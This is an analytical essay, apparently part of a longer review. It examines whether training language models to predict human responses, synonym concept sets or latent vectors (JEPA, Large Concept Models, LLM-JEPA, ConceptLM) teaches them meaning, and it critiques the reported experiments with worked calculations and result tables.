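Suppose 70% of survey participants answer "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The best predictor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 99% has an average loss of 3.2. A human-predictive objective would therefore train a model to predict the mistake, just as it would train it to predict the correct answer on questions that most participants get right.

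People also make systematic mistakes in the two-step task, the planning task with the spaceships. Each spaceship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. Suppose a participant takes the first spaceship, lands on the second one's usual planet, and finds treasure there. To return to that planet, they should take the second spaceship next time. Many people take the first one again because they just found treasure after taking it. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur reproduces these errors.

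A model trained to predict people's answers also learns to predict their mistakes, and how serious a problem this is depends on the account of meaning. Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia has understood the question, and a model can hardly predict that mistake without information about what the question asks. Predicting mistakes can therefore be good evidence that a model represents what people take a sentence to mean, but it is poor evidence that the model represents truth conditions, because a model trained on people's verdicts learns to expect "true" for a false sentence that most people believe.

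A model could distinguish what people will say from what is true, as it must in the story about Ana's keys. But the human-predictive loss measures only how well the model predicts what people will say. If developers want a training target that tracks truth, they will need correct answers from another source.

### Behaviour without cognition

Several groups of cognitive scientists think the approach predicts behaviour but leaves out the mind. Orr and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They contrast it with cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which are programs that specify how memory, learning and decision-making work across many tasks. These programs rule out some behaviour. For example, if people remembered long lists of words better than short ones, that would contradict every established theory. Orr and colleagues think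 Centaur could reproduce such invented data as easily as real data, as long as the invented data contained regularities.

In their title, they borrow a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli to argue that Centaur "isn't even wrong". If Centaur had predicted people no better than chance, it would be unclear whether the fault lay in the data, the fine-tuning, the transformer design or any of 70 billion parameters, so the failure would not have refuted any hypothesis about cognition.

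The charge fits the method better than the trained model. The same kind of network could learn almost any pattern, but once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and some have failed, including its simulated choices in the horizon task. Orr and colleagues themselves distinguish the adaptable system from the fixed model that training produces. A claim that the fixed model represents a particular distinction can be refuted, even if the method has no theory behind it.

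Orr and colleagues also argue that Centaur's success is unsurprising given its size, and say the model is 14 million times the size of its training data. Their figures (70 billion parameters of 16 bits, and 10 million choices of at most 5 bits) give a ratio of about 22,000. Fine-tuning adjusted far fewer than 70 billion parameters. A model's size also cannot by itself explain accurate predictions for people whose data it was not trained on.

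LAPITHS, the framework of Da Pelo and colleagues, takes its name from the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth. It targets what they call the ascription fallacy, which is to infer from human-level performance that a system works as humans do. One part of the framework grades a model on three scales from 0 to 1. Centaur's grades for the two-step task are:

| Scale | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
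| Structure: does it implement the mechanisms that theories propose? | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Generality: how many kinds of ability does it cover? | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Performance: does it match people's choices and errors? | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The weighted total is 0.42. Varying the weights by 30% gave totals from 0.32 to 0.51. For structure, Da Pelo and colleagues require trial-by-trial learning, planning with a map of where the spaceships fly, holding information until the outcome, and human limits on memory. They credit Centaur only with holding information.

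The score for planning is questionable. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur zero because its design has no explicit component that combines flight probabilities with the value of each planet. But a network may learn to do this calculation without a dedicated component, and finding out whether Centaur has would require examining its internal activity during the task. The score therefore measures how far Centaur's design departs from current theories, not what Centaur represents.

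In the other part of the framework, Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that systems without Centaur's training can match its predictions. They gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a retrieval system that looked up information about the task. The models' losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive model.

These numbers are not fully comparable, because the researchers estimated the models' probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times. More seriously, the retrieved information included the outcomes of the current trial, which participants learn only after choosing. When the researchers withheld the outcomes, the loss rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a good score can come from information unrelated to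 how participants decide, but not that Centaur's accuracy is easy to reproduce.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had tested Centaur severely and that it lacks basic human limits. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report on the site Kritik Bakis, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. A University of Edinburgh lecture gives a lower figure for the memory result, describing perfect recall of lists of up to 64 items and failures in which the model lost the whole list at once.

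These failures to predict people count against the first step of the argument, but their bearing on the second is less clear. Liu and Ding faulted Centaur for ignoring their misleading command, whereas Bowers and colleagues object that it behaves implausibly by obeying absurd instructions. Obedience and disobedience can't both be the sign of a model that fails to understand. The relevant comparison is with what people would do given the same instruction, and a person told to respond in one millisecond would understand the instruction but be unable to comply.

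### Instruments rather than theories

Defenders of these models can accept much of this criticism. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the Centaur paper, calls a broadly predictive model a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. Marcel Binz, who led the work, suggests using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories. Oh and Gobet likewise describe their smaller models as scientific instruments.

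*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one such use, scientific regret minimisation. As in Oh and Gobet's proposal, researchers use the language model's successful predictions to find what an interpretable model is missing, and then revise that model. In the example from the Centaur paper, the revised model predicted people as well as Centaur did and remained interpretable. The explanation comes from the revised model, so how Centaur works does not matter for this purpose.

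A model used only as an instrument must still meet some standards. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. They accept that a simulator of participants need not explain behaviour either, but argue that it must generate realistic behaviour. Centaur often did not. Oh and Gobet add that nobody has tested whether their models extrapolate to conditions more extreme than those in the training data. They also cite a warning that cheap artificial data could draw psychologists towards questions that the models handle well.

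The reply creates a problem for the four-step argument. A barometer is useful for forecasting rain whether or not it represents anything about clouds. If Centaur is useful in the same way, its accuracy is no longer a reason to think that it represents meaning, and the second step needs a different kind of evidence.

### Tests that would strengthen the inference

Interventions on representations would provide some of that evidence. Researchers could run a model on "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", then copy the internal activity that they believe encodes the roles from the second run into the first. The model should predict that people will say the man needs a bandage before the change, and that the dog does after it. Its answer to which animal was involved should stay the same. Copying an equal amount of activity from elsewhere in the network should not have this effect. These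 results would show that the model uses information about the roles, which neither decoding nor a good average score can establish.

A second kind of test changes the meaning but keeps the wording as similar as possible, as in the announcement about J and F. It measures how far the prediction moves between the two versions. If 95% of people stay with J in one version and 5% in the other, the log-odds of choosing J change by $2\ln 19 \approx 5.9$. A good predictor's log-odds should change by a similar amount, while the repeating model's don't change. Such tests need human answers to both versions.

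The people should also read the same text as the model. Orr and colleagues point out that many of the original experiments used pictures and timed displays, whereas Centaur received written descriptions. They imagine giving people the written version of an experiment in which participants press a button for one colour and do nothing for another. People would first read roughly 135,000 recorded trials, to match Centaur's training. A fairer comparison would give each person the text of one session, because people already have a lifetime of other experience, just as Centaur already has its pretraining.

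The last kind of test measures how well a model transfers to new tasks. *BehaviorBench* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a systematic picture of how well such models perform across tasks, contexts and populations. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) holds out whole studies. For experiments from five journals in psychology and management, it trains on 63 studies and evaluates on 15 others. This is stricter than holding out participants, because the model cannot learn from other participants how people behave in the experiment it is tested on.

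A model may predict people's choices in a new study by using a shortcut it learned from earlier ones. Replacing the spaceships in a planning task with magic carpets changes the story, but people still tend to repeat choices that were rewarded. A better test would change the task so that this pattern no longer holds. If the instructions say that each slot machine can pay out only once, people who understand them will leave a machine as soon as it pays. A model that has learned only to expect repetition after a win will predict that they stay.

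## Counting words with the same meaning as correct

The third step of the four-step argument needs a target that a program can compute for any text. The simplest candidate is a concept set, a group of words with the same meaning, where the model gets credit for predicting any word in the group. Three papers co-written by the computer scientist Chen Shani train models with such sets. The sets come from a dictionary or from language models, not from measured human responses. The papers therefore test whether a meaning-based objective works, but not whether models that predict people could supply the target.

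### "Mom" and "mother"

Suppose a model gives "mom" a probability of 0.30 and "mother" 0.25, and spreads the remaining 0.45 over other words. The text has "mother". The next-token loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats, while a loss on the pair's total probability is −ln 0.55, or 0.60. The difference of 0.79 is −ln(0.25/0.55), the surprisal of "mother" for someone who already knows that the word is one of the two. For any word $v$ in a set $T$,

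$$-\ln \pi(v) = -\ln \pi(T) - \ln \pi(v \mid T),$$

where $\pi(T)$ is the set's total probability and $\pi(v \mid T)$ is the share of it that goes to $v$. So the next-token loss already contains the set loss, plus a term for the choice of word. Switching to the set's total removes that term and adds nothing.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the words' raw scores up or down. The loss in the last row, which Iyer and colleagues use, averages the negative log-probabilities of the words in the set.

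| Loss | Value | "mother" | "mom" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 1.39 | +0.75 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Total of the set | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.45 |
| Average over the set | 1.30 | +0.25 | +0.20 | −0.45 |

All three losses lower the probability of the other words equally and differ only in how they treat the pair. The set-total loss raises each member in proportion to its current probability, so a text containing "mother" slightly increases this model's preference for "mom". This happens even in an obituary, where people mostly write "mother". The model no longer learns how these words differ in register, or that British writers prefer "mum". The averaged loss has a different fault, which is that its minimum gives every word in the set the same probability. If "mama" were also on the list, the model would learn to use it a third of the time.

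Mixing the set-total loss with the next-token loss, in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, gives

$$-\ln \pi(T) - (1-\lambda)\ln \pi(v \mid T).$$

If the sets available in a context don't overlap, the mixture has the same minimum as the next-token loss for any $\lambda$ below 1, with each word's probability equal to the share of the time writers use it. The mixture only gives less weight to the choice between synonyms, which could help when data are scarce, if the model has more important things to learn first.

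### Where the sets come from

Iyer and colleagues covered only nouns. They took synonyms and hypernyms (more general terms) either from the dictionary-like database WordNet or from a language model given the sentence. For example, "cake" has "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms and "dessert" as a hypernym. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and newspaper abstracts. Some versions used the averaged loss, while others kept the next-token loss and added a copy of each sentence for every alternative noun.

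Zhang and colleagues built the sets from each model's own predictions, for verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. They took the model's 100 most probable next words, then either kept up to ten whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with that of the original word, or had the instruction-tuned version of the same model pick the synonyms. They trained nine base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about two million tokens. Their main results use $\lambda = 1$, so at these words the models learned only from the set's total probability. The training program switched the set loss off once that total passed 60%, but this happened less than 1% of the time.

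Zheng and Shani's method, Conceptizer, uses one fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts for all models. WordNet and two language models with about 70 billion parameters proposed synonyms for more than two million word occurrences in educational web pages. A third language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, judged which synonyms fitted each sentence. Of the 43 candidates for "safety" in "practice the following sun safety tips", it kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" and rejected "security". The researchers then merged overlapping groups of synonyms into concepts.

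A word can belong to many concepts. Conceptizer divides its probability equally among them, so the probability of concept $c$ is

$$p(c) = \sum_{v \in c} \frac{\pi(v)}{n_v},$$

where $n_v$ is the number of concepts that contain $v$. The concept loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a target $q$ that the researchers compute from the word in the text and its approved synonyms:

$$L_{\mathrm{concept}} = -\sum_c q(c)\ln p(c).$$

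The full objective is the next-token loss, plus 0.6 times the concept loss, plus 0.5 times a penalty for drifting from the original model at all other positions.

In the sun example, the smallest Llama model initially gives a probability of 32% each to "safety", which belongs to nine concepts, and "protection", which belongs to 22. The concept they share therefore gets only about 5%, while its target is 69%. The model can't reach that target because every token in the concept also belongs to at least one other concept, which caps the concept's probability at 50%. In about 58% of Llama's training targets, the main concept's target probability is higher than any model could give it. The loss also raises the scores of "fortress" and "bunker", which belong to the same concept, but only very slightly because their initial probabilities are so low.

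In the smallest Llama model, "safety" and its three synonyms had a combined probability of 71% after training with the concept loss, surprisingly lower than the 76% after ordinary next-token training on the same text. In the smallest Falcon model, the figures were 47% and 77%. Only the smallest Qwen model gave the four words more probability with the concept loss. This example covers a single position in the training text, and the concept loss looks better in the averages on new text.

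### Effects on perplexity

Zheng and Shani looked at positions in new text that had a concept target. The smallest Llama model typically gave the word that occurred there a probability of 0.10% after next-token training and 0.27% after concept training. The synonyms' total probability rose from 0.22% to 0.46%. All nine models improved in both ways. The smallest Llama's perplexity over all tokens rose, though, from 17.85 to 19.31, which is an increase in loss of about 0.08 nats per token. The gain at positions with a concept target was 1.0 nat, but these made up only one in 1,900 of the new tokens, so the gain averaged about 0.0005 nats over the whole text.

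Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Compared with next-token training, their set loss lowered perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives but raised it by one or two points overall. Surprisingly, a loss that ignores the choice between synonyms made the exact content word easier to predict, probably because it shifts training towards such words. When the researchers kept the next-token loss and multiplied its weight on content words by five, perplexity on those words fell further than with the set loss. In a similar control, Zheng and Shani put the weight of their concept loss on the word that occurred. For the smallest Llama, this lowered perplexity at the target positions to 219, compared with 367 for the concept loss.

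Iyer and colleagues' results depend heavily on how they used the alternatives. The table gives next-token perplexity on new text for models trained on all three kinds of text combined. Where there are two figures, the first is for sets from a language model and the second is for sets from WordNet.

| Training | Synonyms | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|
| Original words only | 123 | 63 |
| Alternatives as extra data | 141, 131 | 56, 64 |
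| Averaged loss | 2,717, 2,717 | 244, 228 |

The paper's claim that concept training lowers perplexity rests on extra data, mainly hypernyms from a language model, while the changed loss did far worse. Zheng and Shani point out that the extra data and the averaged loss amount to the same objective when every alternative is a single token, so much of this large gap probably comes from how the researchers implemented the two versions. The baselines also differ by a factor of two, although both used only the original nouns. Something unrelated to concepts, perhaps how often the data repeated each sentence, therefore had a larger effect than the best concept method.

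### Human similarity judgements

Zhang and colleagues give the best evidence that concept sets bring models closer to people. They represented each sentence by the average of the model's final-layer vectors, then measured how well the cosines between sentences correlated with people's similarity ratings in nine collections. Concept training beat next-token training in all nine models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. Replacing the sets with random words at full strength lowered the scores by 4.5 to 30 points, so the content of the sets matters. The version with extra weight on content words also scored lower than concept sets.

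Conceptizer did not reproduce this advantage. It correlated better with human ratings than next-token training did in only three of nine models, and no difference was much more than one point. An important difference could be that Conceptizer keeps the full next-token loss, which continues to separate synonyms. This may matter more than the small share of training positions to which Zheng and Shani gave concept targets (0.15% to 0.24%), because Zhang and colleagues found that one concept set per passage, or roughly one position in 200, worked about as well as sets for every content word.

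One set per passage is enough, which is a reason to doubt that the models learn much about meaning. If they were learning which words are synonyms, more sets should teach them more. In the Llama and Falcon models, the correlation was highest with one set per passage and a quarter of the data. Zhang and colleagues think a few examples are enough to teach a general bias. That fits their method, since a model that draws up its own lists can't learn new synonyms from them.

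They also gave their models a second round of training specifically for sentence embeddings. This contrastive training moves a sentence's embedding towards that of a sentence it entails and away from that of a sentence that contradicts it. The table shows the correlations with human ratings for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| First round of training | Before contrastive training | After |
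|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 79.6 |
| Next token | 44.2 | 80.1 |
| Concept sets | 48.5 | 79.8 |
| Random sets | 18.9 | 79.9 |

The other models converged in the same way. Even the model trained on random sets recovered completely, so it must have kept most of the information it needed or relearned it quickly from 50,000 examples. A low score before contrastive training is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks this information, since averaging the final-layer vectors may simply fail to capture it. The gain from concept sets could also come from rearranging the vectors rather than from adding information about what sentences mean.

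Training on synonyms and testing on similarity also overlap. The model computes next-word probabilities from its final-layer vector, so rewarding both "mom" and "mother" after the same words makes the vectors for contexts that lead to either word more similar. This makes the averaged vectors of paraphrases more similar too, which is much of what the similarity collections test. One version of the method even uses cosine similarity to select the synonyms. The test is not circular, because the human ratings are independent of the synonym sets, but it covers the aspect of meaning closest to the training target.

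### Tests beyond similarity

Zhang and colleagues report better results on science questions and no benefit on commonsense ones. Zheng and Shani found similar results. Conceptizer beat next-token training by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on four sets of science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 points on classifying sentiment, emotion and toxicity. These gains are small but appeared in all nine models.

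They don't appear to depend on synonyms. The table gives accuracy on the science questions for the smallest model in each family, including results for the control that puts the extra weight on the word that occurred.

| Model | Next token | Concept loss | Extra weight on the same words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 58.0% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.0% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Falcon3 1B | 62.3% | 64.0% | 64.4% |

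The control never counts a synonym as correct, yet it did better than the concept loss in two of the three models and had comparable results on sentiment and commonsense. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little, but both columns show a clear improvement over ordinary training. Random synonyms produced about half of the improvement in the Llama model. The fourth step of the argument depends on the gain coming from the meaning of the target, but for these tasks a simpler explanation is that practising certain nouns, verbs and adjectives helps a model answer questions about science.

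Iyer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on seven benchmarks and concluded that concept training was consistently better. The best concept-trained model beat the next-token baselines on five benchmarks, tied with one on detecting hate speech, and lost on SNLI, a test of entailment, with 85.5% against 87.2%. But this compares the best of 32 concept-trained models with the best of eight baselines, and the best of 32 would usually win even if the method made no difference. The scores also varied widely, with one concept method scoring between 34% and 84% on another entailment test depending on its training text.

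### Who decides that two words are equivalent

Language models made most of these decisions about synonyms, and their results differed. For Qwen3 1.7B, the embedding filter found an average of 8.1 synonyms per content word, but the prompted model found only 3.0 for the same words. Few English words have eight exact synonyms in a given sentence, so the embedding filter must have admitted many words that were merely related. It could also admit opposites such as "hot" and "cold", which occur in similar contexts. Yet the two versions had almost the same correlation with human ratings, 48.5 and 48.2. Random words do harm, but it seems to matter little whether the sets contain synonyms or loosely related words.

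Conceptizer's judge was stricter but still made doubtful choices. The researchers ran it three times per sentence and kept every word it approved at least once. It accepted "protection" for "safety" in "safety assessment of herbal medicines", which changes what is being assessed. The program can also assign a word to the wrong concept. In "light water reactor", where "light" refers to the type of water, one version of the target still rewarded words related to illumination. Zheng and Shani acknowledge that the same judge selected the synonyms for training and for the test on new text. The higher probability of synonyms therefore shows that the models learned to match the judge's choices, which may differ from people's.

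People could do the judging instead. Researchers could show them a sentence with one word replaced and ask whether it still means the same thing, then train a model to predict their answers and use that model to build the sets. The training target would then come from a model that predicts human judgements, which is the link in the four-step argument that these experiments lack.

### Negation and word order

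None of these losses targets the difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Each word has much the same synonyms in both sentences. A model can learn who bit whom from the earlier words in the text, but it does so through ordinary prediction, and crediting "hound" as well as "dog" adds nothing to that.

Negation raises a similar problem. The set for "hard" could be "hard", "difficult" and "tough" after both "the exam was" and "the exam was not", so a model that ignored "not" might do equally well on the set loss. Conceptizer has one explicit rule about negation, which excludes words that follow a hyphenated negating prefix, such as "judgmental" in "non-judgmental".

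Hypernyms (more general words) are worse, because negation reverses which sentence entails the other. "There is cake left" entails "there is dessert left", but "there is no cake left" does not entail "there is no dessert left", since there may still be ice cream. Training that accepts "dessert" for "cake" in both sentences rewards an invalid inference in the second. On the inferential account of meaning, such a loss teaches the model something wrong about the meaning of "no", one of the most common words in English.

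### Larger models

The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, and all the researchers started from models that had already trained on trillions of tokens. Conceptizer's advantage over next-token training on science questions shrank between the smallest and largest model of each family, from 1.2 to 0.5 points in Llama, from 1.2 to 0.7 in Qwen and from 1.8 to 1.1 in Falcon. The largest Llama model scored 69.0% before any further training and 68.6% after concept training. The gains in sentiment classification did not shrink, and neither did the gains in similarity in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the trend is weak evidence that larger models benefit less.

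There are other reasons to expect less benefit at scale. A model that has seen "mom" and "mother" in millions of contexts has already learned that they are often interchangeable, without a loss that groups them. Conceptizer's training signal also comes from models roughly 9 to 120 times the size of those it trained, so some of the benefit may be distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. A developer training a frontier model would have no larger model to use as a judge, so the sets would have to come from the model itself or from people.

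The method might help more during pretraining, when a model hasn't yet learned which words are related. A developer could test this by training two models from scratch at each of several sizes, all on the same text, one with concept sets and the other with extra weight on the same words. If synonyms help, the model trained with concept sets should do better, and comparing the difference across sizes would show whether the benefit disappears as models grow.

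## Predicting a vector instead of a word

A concept set has to list its acceptable words, and no list covers every way of finishing a sentence. Latent prediction uses distances between vectors instead of a list. An encoder network turns the missing or upcoming text into a vector, a predictor network predicts that vector from the context, and the loss is the distance between the two vectors. If the encoder gives "she agreed" and "she said yes" nearly the same vector, the loss is close to zero when the model predicts the vector for one and the text contains the other.

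The design is best known from image recognition, where it is called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) note that predicting vectors has worked far better in vision than reconstructing the raw input, and ask whether language models could benefit too.

### A loss with a trivial solution

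Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, write the loss for one hidden piece of an input as

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x_C),\, p_j\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_{\bar\theta}(x)^{(j)}\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_C$ is the visible part of the input $x$, and $f_\theta$ is the encoder that processes it. The predictor $g_\phi$ also receives $p_j$, the position of the hidden piece. A second encoder, $f_{\bar\theta}$, processes the whole input and produces the target.

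The easiest way to minimise this loss is for both encoders to give every text the same vector. The predictor then only has to output that vector for the loss to be zero, and the model learns nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Next-token training doesn't have this problem, because the text fixes the right answers in advance.

JEPA models have two standard defences against collapse. The first is stop-gradient, written sg, which lets training move the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. The second is to make the target encoder a slow-moving average of the other encoder. In Dinh and Vo's experiments, each step computes the target encoder's new parameters by giving 99.6% of the weight to its old parameters and 0.4% to the other encoder's. Both make collapse less likely, but a collapsed model still has a loss of zero. Other methods raise the loss of a collapsed model. Contrastive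 training requires the prediction to be closer to the right target than to wrong ones, which is impossible if all targets are identical. VICReg and Barlow Twins add penalties when the vectors vary too little or their coordinates duplicate one another. Developers can also freeze the target encoder, or keep the next-token loss so that the encoder has to retain the information it needs to predict words.

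### The average of two continuations

Suppose that a text can continue in two equally likely ways, whose vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. If the model predicts $(a,b)$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12\big[(a-1)^2+b^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[(a+1)^2+b^2\big] = a^2+b^2+1.$$

The minimum is at $(0,0)$, which matches neither continuation and may not be the vector of any sentence. A next-token model in the same situation can give each continuation a probability of 50%.

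The best prediction under squared error is the average of the possible targets, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining error is the variance of the targets, which is 1 in this example. No predictor can reduce it, but the encoder can by moving the targets closer together. If it moves the two targets to $(0.1,0)$ and $(-0.1,0)$, the remaining error falls to 0.01. Training therefore rewards an encoder for making plausible continuations harder to tell apart, which is a step towards collapse.

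Averaging does little harm when the continuations mean the same thing. If "mom" is at $(1,0)$ and "mother" is at $(0.98, 0.2)$, their average is only about 0.1 away from each. So latent prediction works best on the synonyms that critics of next-token training complain about, and has trouble when the continuations have different meanings.

Even then, an average can preserve the alternatives. If four continuations each have their own axis, an average of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$ means that the first two are equally likely and the others impossible. In the two-dimensional example, $(0,0)$ is also the average of $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so the alternatives can't be recovered from it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which is far too few to give every possible sentence its own axis, so how much the average loses depends on how the encoder arranges the sentences.

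### Images and text compared

Dinh and Vo argue that averaging explains why JEPA suits images better than text. The area around a hidden patch of a photograph usually makes clear what the patch contains, whereas several different phrases could often fill a gap in a sentence. They tested this by training an image model on 100,000 photographs and a text model, T-JEPA, on 100,000 sentences from the web, with the same training schedule. They hid one to five passages of up to five tokens in each sentence.

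The image model improved steadily. In the text model, an estimate of how much the context revealed about the target never exceeded 0.35 nats on new sentences. After 9,340 training steps, the loss on new sentences rose sharply. The vectors later collapsed until they varied along little more than one direction. In five repetitions with different sentences, the targets were hard to predict before the vectors collapsed, as expected from the theory.

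In a second experiment, Dinh and Vo trained several kinds of text model on three million sentences, froze them, and used their vectors to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to label sentence pairs for entailment. BYOL, one of the comparison methods, trains a model to match the vectors of two versions of a sentence. Dinh and Vo made these versions by either hiding or replacing words.

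| Model | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| BYOL, hidden words | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Barlow Twins, hidden words | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| BERT, which predicts the hidden words | 81.9% | 59.7% |

BYOL failed when words were missing and did much better when they were replaced with other words, which supports the averaging explanation. But the replacements came from a BERT model already trained to predict tokens, so that version also had some help from token prediction.

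The evidence that the collapse happens is stronger than the evidence that ambiguity causes it. Dinh and Vo estimated the variance of text targets by filling each gap with 16 completions from a language model, but for images they used altered copies of the hidden region. Copies of one right answer will tend to vary less than 16 different answers, in text as well as images. Even by these measures, the two variances were about equal until roughly step 7,000. The text model also became unstable while the learning rate was still rising, and it collapsed sooner with other schedules, so the optimisation may be partly responsible.

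*data2vec*, a 2022 method, is a counterexample. It trains a model to predict vectors for masked input, rather than tokens. The vectors come from a copy of the model whose weights are averaged over time. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), data2vec achieves competitive results in language, vision and speech. Its success suggests that predicting vectors for hidden text can work, and that the details of the training method matter a great deal. Dinh and Vo call data2vec an important precursor. They claim only that latent prediction for language has to preserve several plausible completions, not that it is impossible.

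### Meta's Large Concept Model

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) predict whole sentences, which they call "concepts". They use SONAR, an existing system that turns sentences in 200 languages into vectors and back. A program splits a document into sentences, and SONAR's encoder turns each one into a vector. The Large Concept Model predicts the next vector from the previous ones, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into words. Because SONAR stays frozen, its vectors cannot collapse during training. The model also handles much shorter sequences than a token-level model, because an average sentence contains 10 to 20 tokens.

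The simplest version minimises squared error, so it runs into the averaging problem. Barrault and colleagues recognise that a context can have many plausible continuations with different meanings. They therefore tried diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the model receives a noisy version of the next sentence's vector,

$$z = \alpha x + \sigma\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the true vector, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha^2+\sigma^2=1$. It has to recover $x$, again with squared error as the loss.

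The best prediction is still an average, but it now gives more weight to the continuations that are more likely to have produced $z$. For the two continuations above, the first coordinate of this average is $\tanh(\alpha z_1/\sigma^2)$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate of $z$. With equal parts signal and noise ($\alpha^2=\sigma^2=0.5$), $z_1=0.3$ gives 0.40, which already leans towards $(1,0)$. At a later step with less noise ($\sigma^2=0.1$), $z_1=0.4$ gives 0.999. To generate a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and repeats the prediction perhaps 40 times as the noise is reduced. The random start determines the final continuation, so different runs can produce different sentences, and none has to be the average.

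The researchers also tried replacing SONAR's continuous vectors with combinations of learned codes. They compared the designs in models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of one design on about 2.7 trillion tokens. InfoQ (2025) reports that the larger model beat Llama-3.1-8B on XLSum, a multilingual test of news summarisation, without training on that task. Meta acknowledged that there was "still a long path" to the performance of its strongest rivals.

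The result on summaries is hard to attribute to the training objective. Barrault and colleagues stress their model's performance in many languages, but it receives its sentences through SONAR, which already supports 200 languages by their count, compared with 8 for Llama 3. A fairer test of the objective would be to train an ordinary next-token model on all the multilingual data used for SONAR and the concept model, then compare it with the concept model in English and in other languages separately.

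### Pairs of texts with the same content

LLM-JEPA keeps the next-token loss and adds a latent one. It needs pairs of texts that express the same content in different forms, such as the description "lines that contain a digit" and the search pattern `.*[0-9].*`. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{text})),\ \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big),$$

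where $d$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity. The language model serves as the encoder for both texts. The survey reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on search patterns, school mathematics and database queries. It also names the main limitation, which is that most text does not come in such pairs.

*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) found that LLM-JEPA kept making mistakes even when the vectors of a description and its search pattern had a cosine similarity close to one. The paper adds experience replay, which stores earlier training pairs and trains on them again with both the next-token and the latent loss. The table gives the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at writing search patterns.

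| Training | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 56% |
| LLM-JEPA | 68.8% |
| LLM-JEPA, extra loss on the current examples | 81.2% |
| ER-JEPA, replaying random earlier examples | 85.0% |

The figure for ordinary fine-tuning is calculated from the errors that Pu and colleagues counted. LLM-JEPA clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with the same computation. But applying the loss a second time to the current examples, without replaying old ones, produced about three quarters of ER-JEPA's further gain. The repeated loss contains both terms, so this comparison doesn't show whether the latent term helped. Results also varied between runs. LLM-JEPA averaged only 62% when trained on as many tokens as ER-JEPA, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

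ER-JEPA wrote more correct search patterns than LLM-JEPA, even though its vectors were slightly less similar within pairs. One wrong character makes a search pattern wrong, so two patterns can be nearly identical under the latent loss and still match completely different lines of text.

### Concepts made of four tokens

In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) build the prediction target for their model, ConceptLM, from the model's own activity.

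1. The early layers produce a vector for each token, and the model averages these vectors over every four tokens. The result is the "concept".
2. The model divides each concept into segments and matches each segment to the nearest entry in a learned table, called a codebook.
3. Extra layers read the concepts so far and predict weights for the codebook entries of the next one. The weighted sum of the entries is the predicted concept.
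4. The model adds this prediction to its token vectors, and the later layers use them to predict the next token.

The training objective has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lVert \hat c - c \rVert^2 + L_{\text{codebook}}.$$

Here $c$ is the actual next concept and $\hat c$ the predicted one. The last term keeps the codebook entries close to the concepts that occur. The model is still trained on the next-token loss, so it cannot collapse without becoming useless at predicting words.

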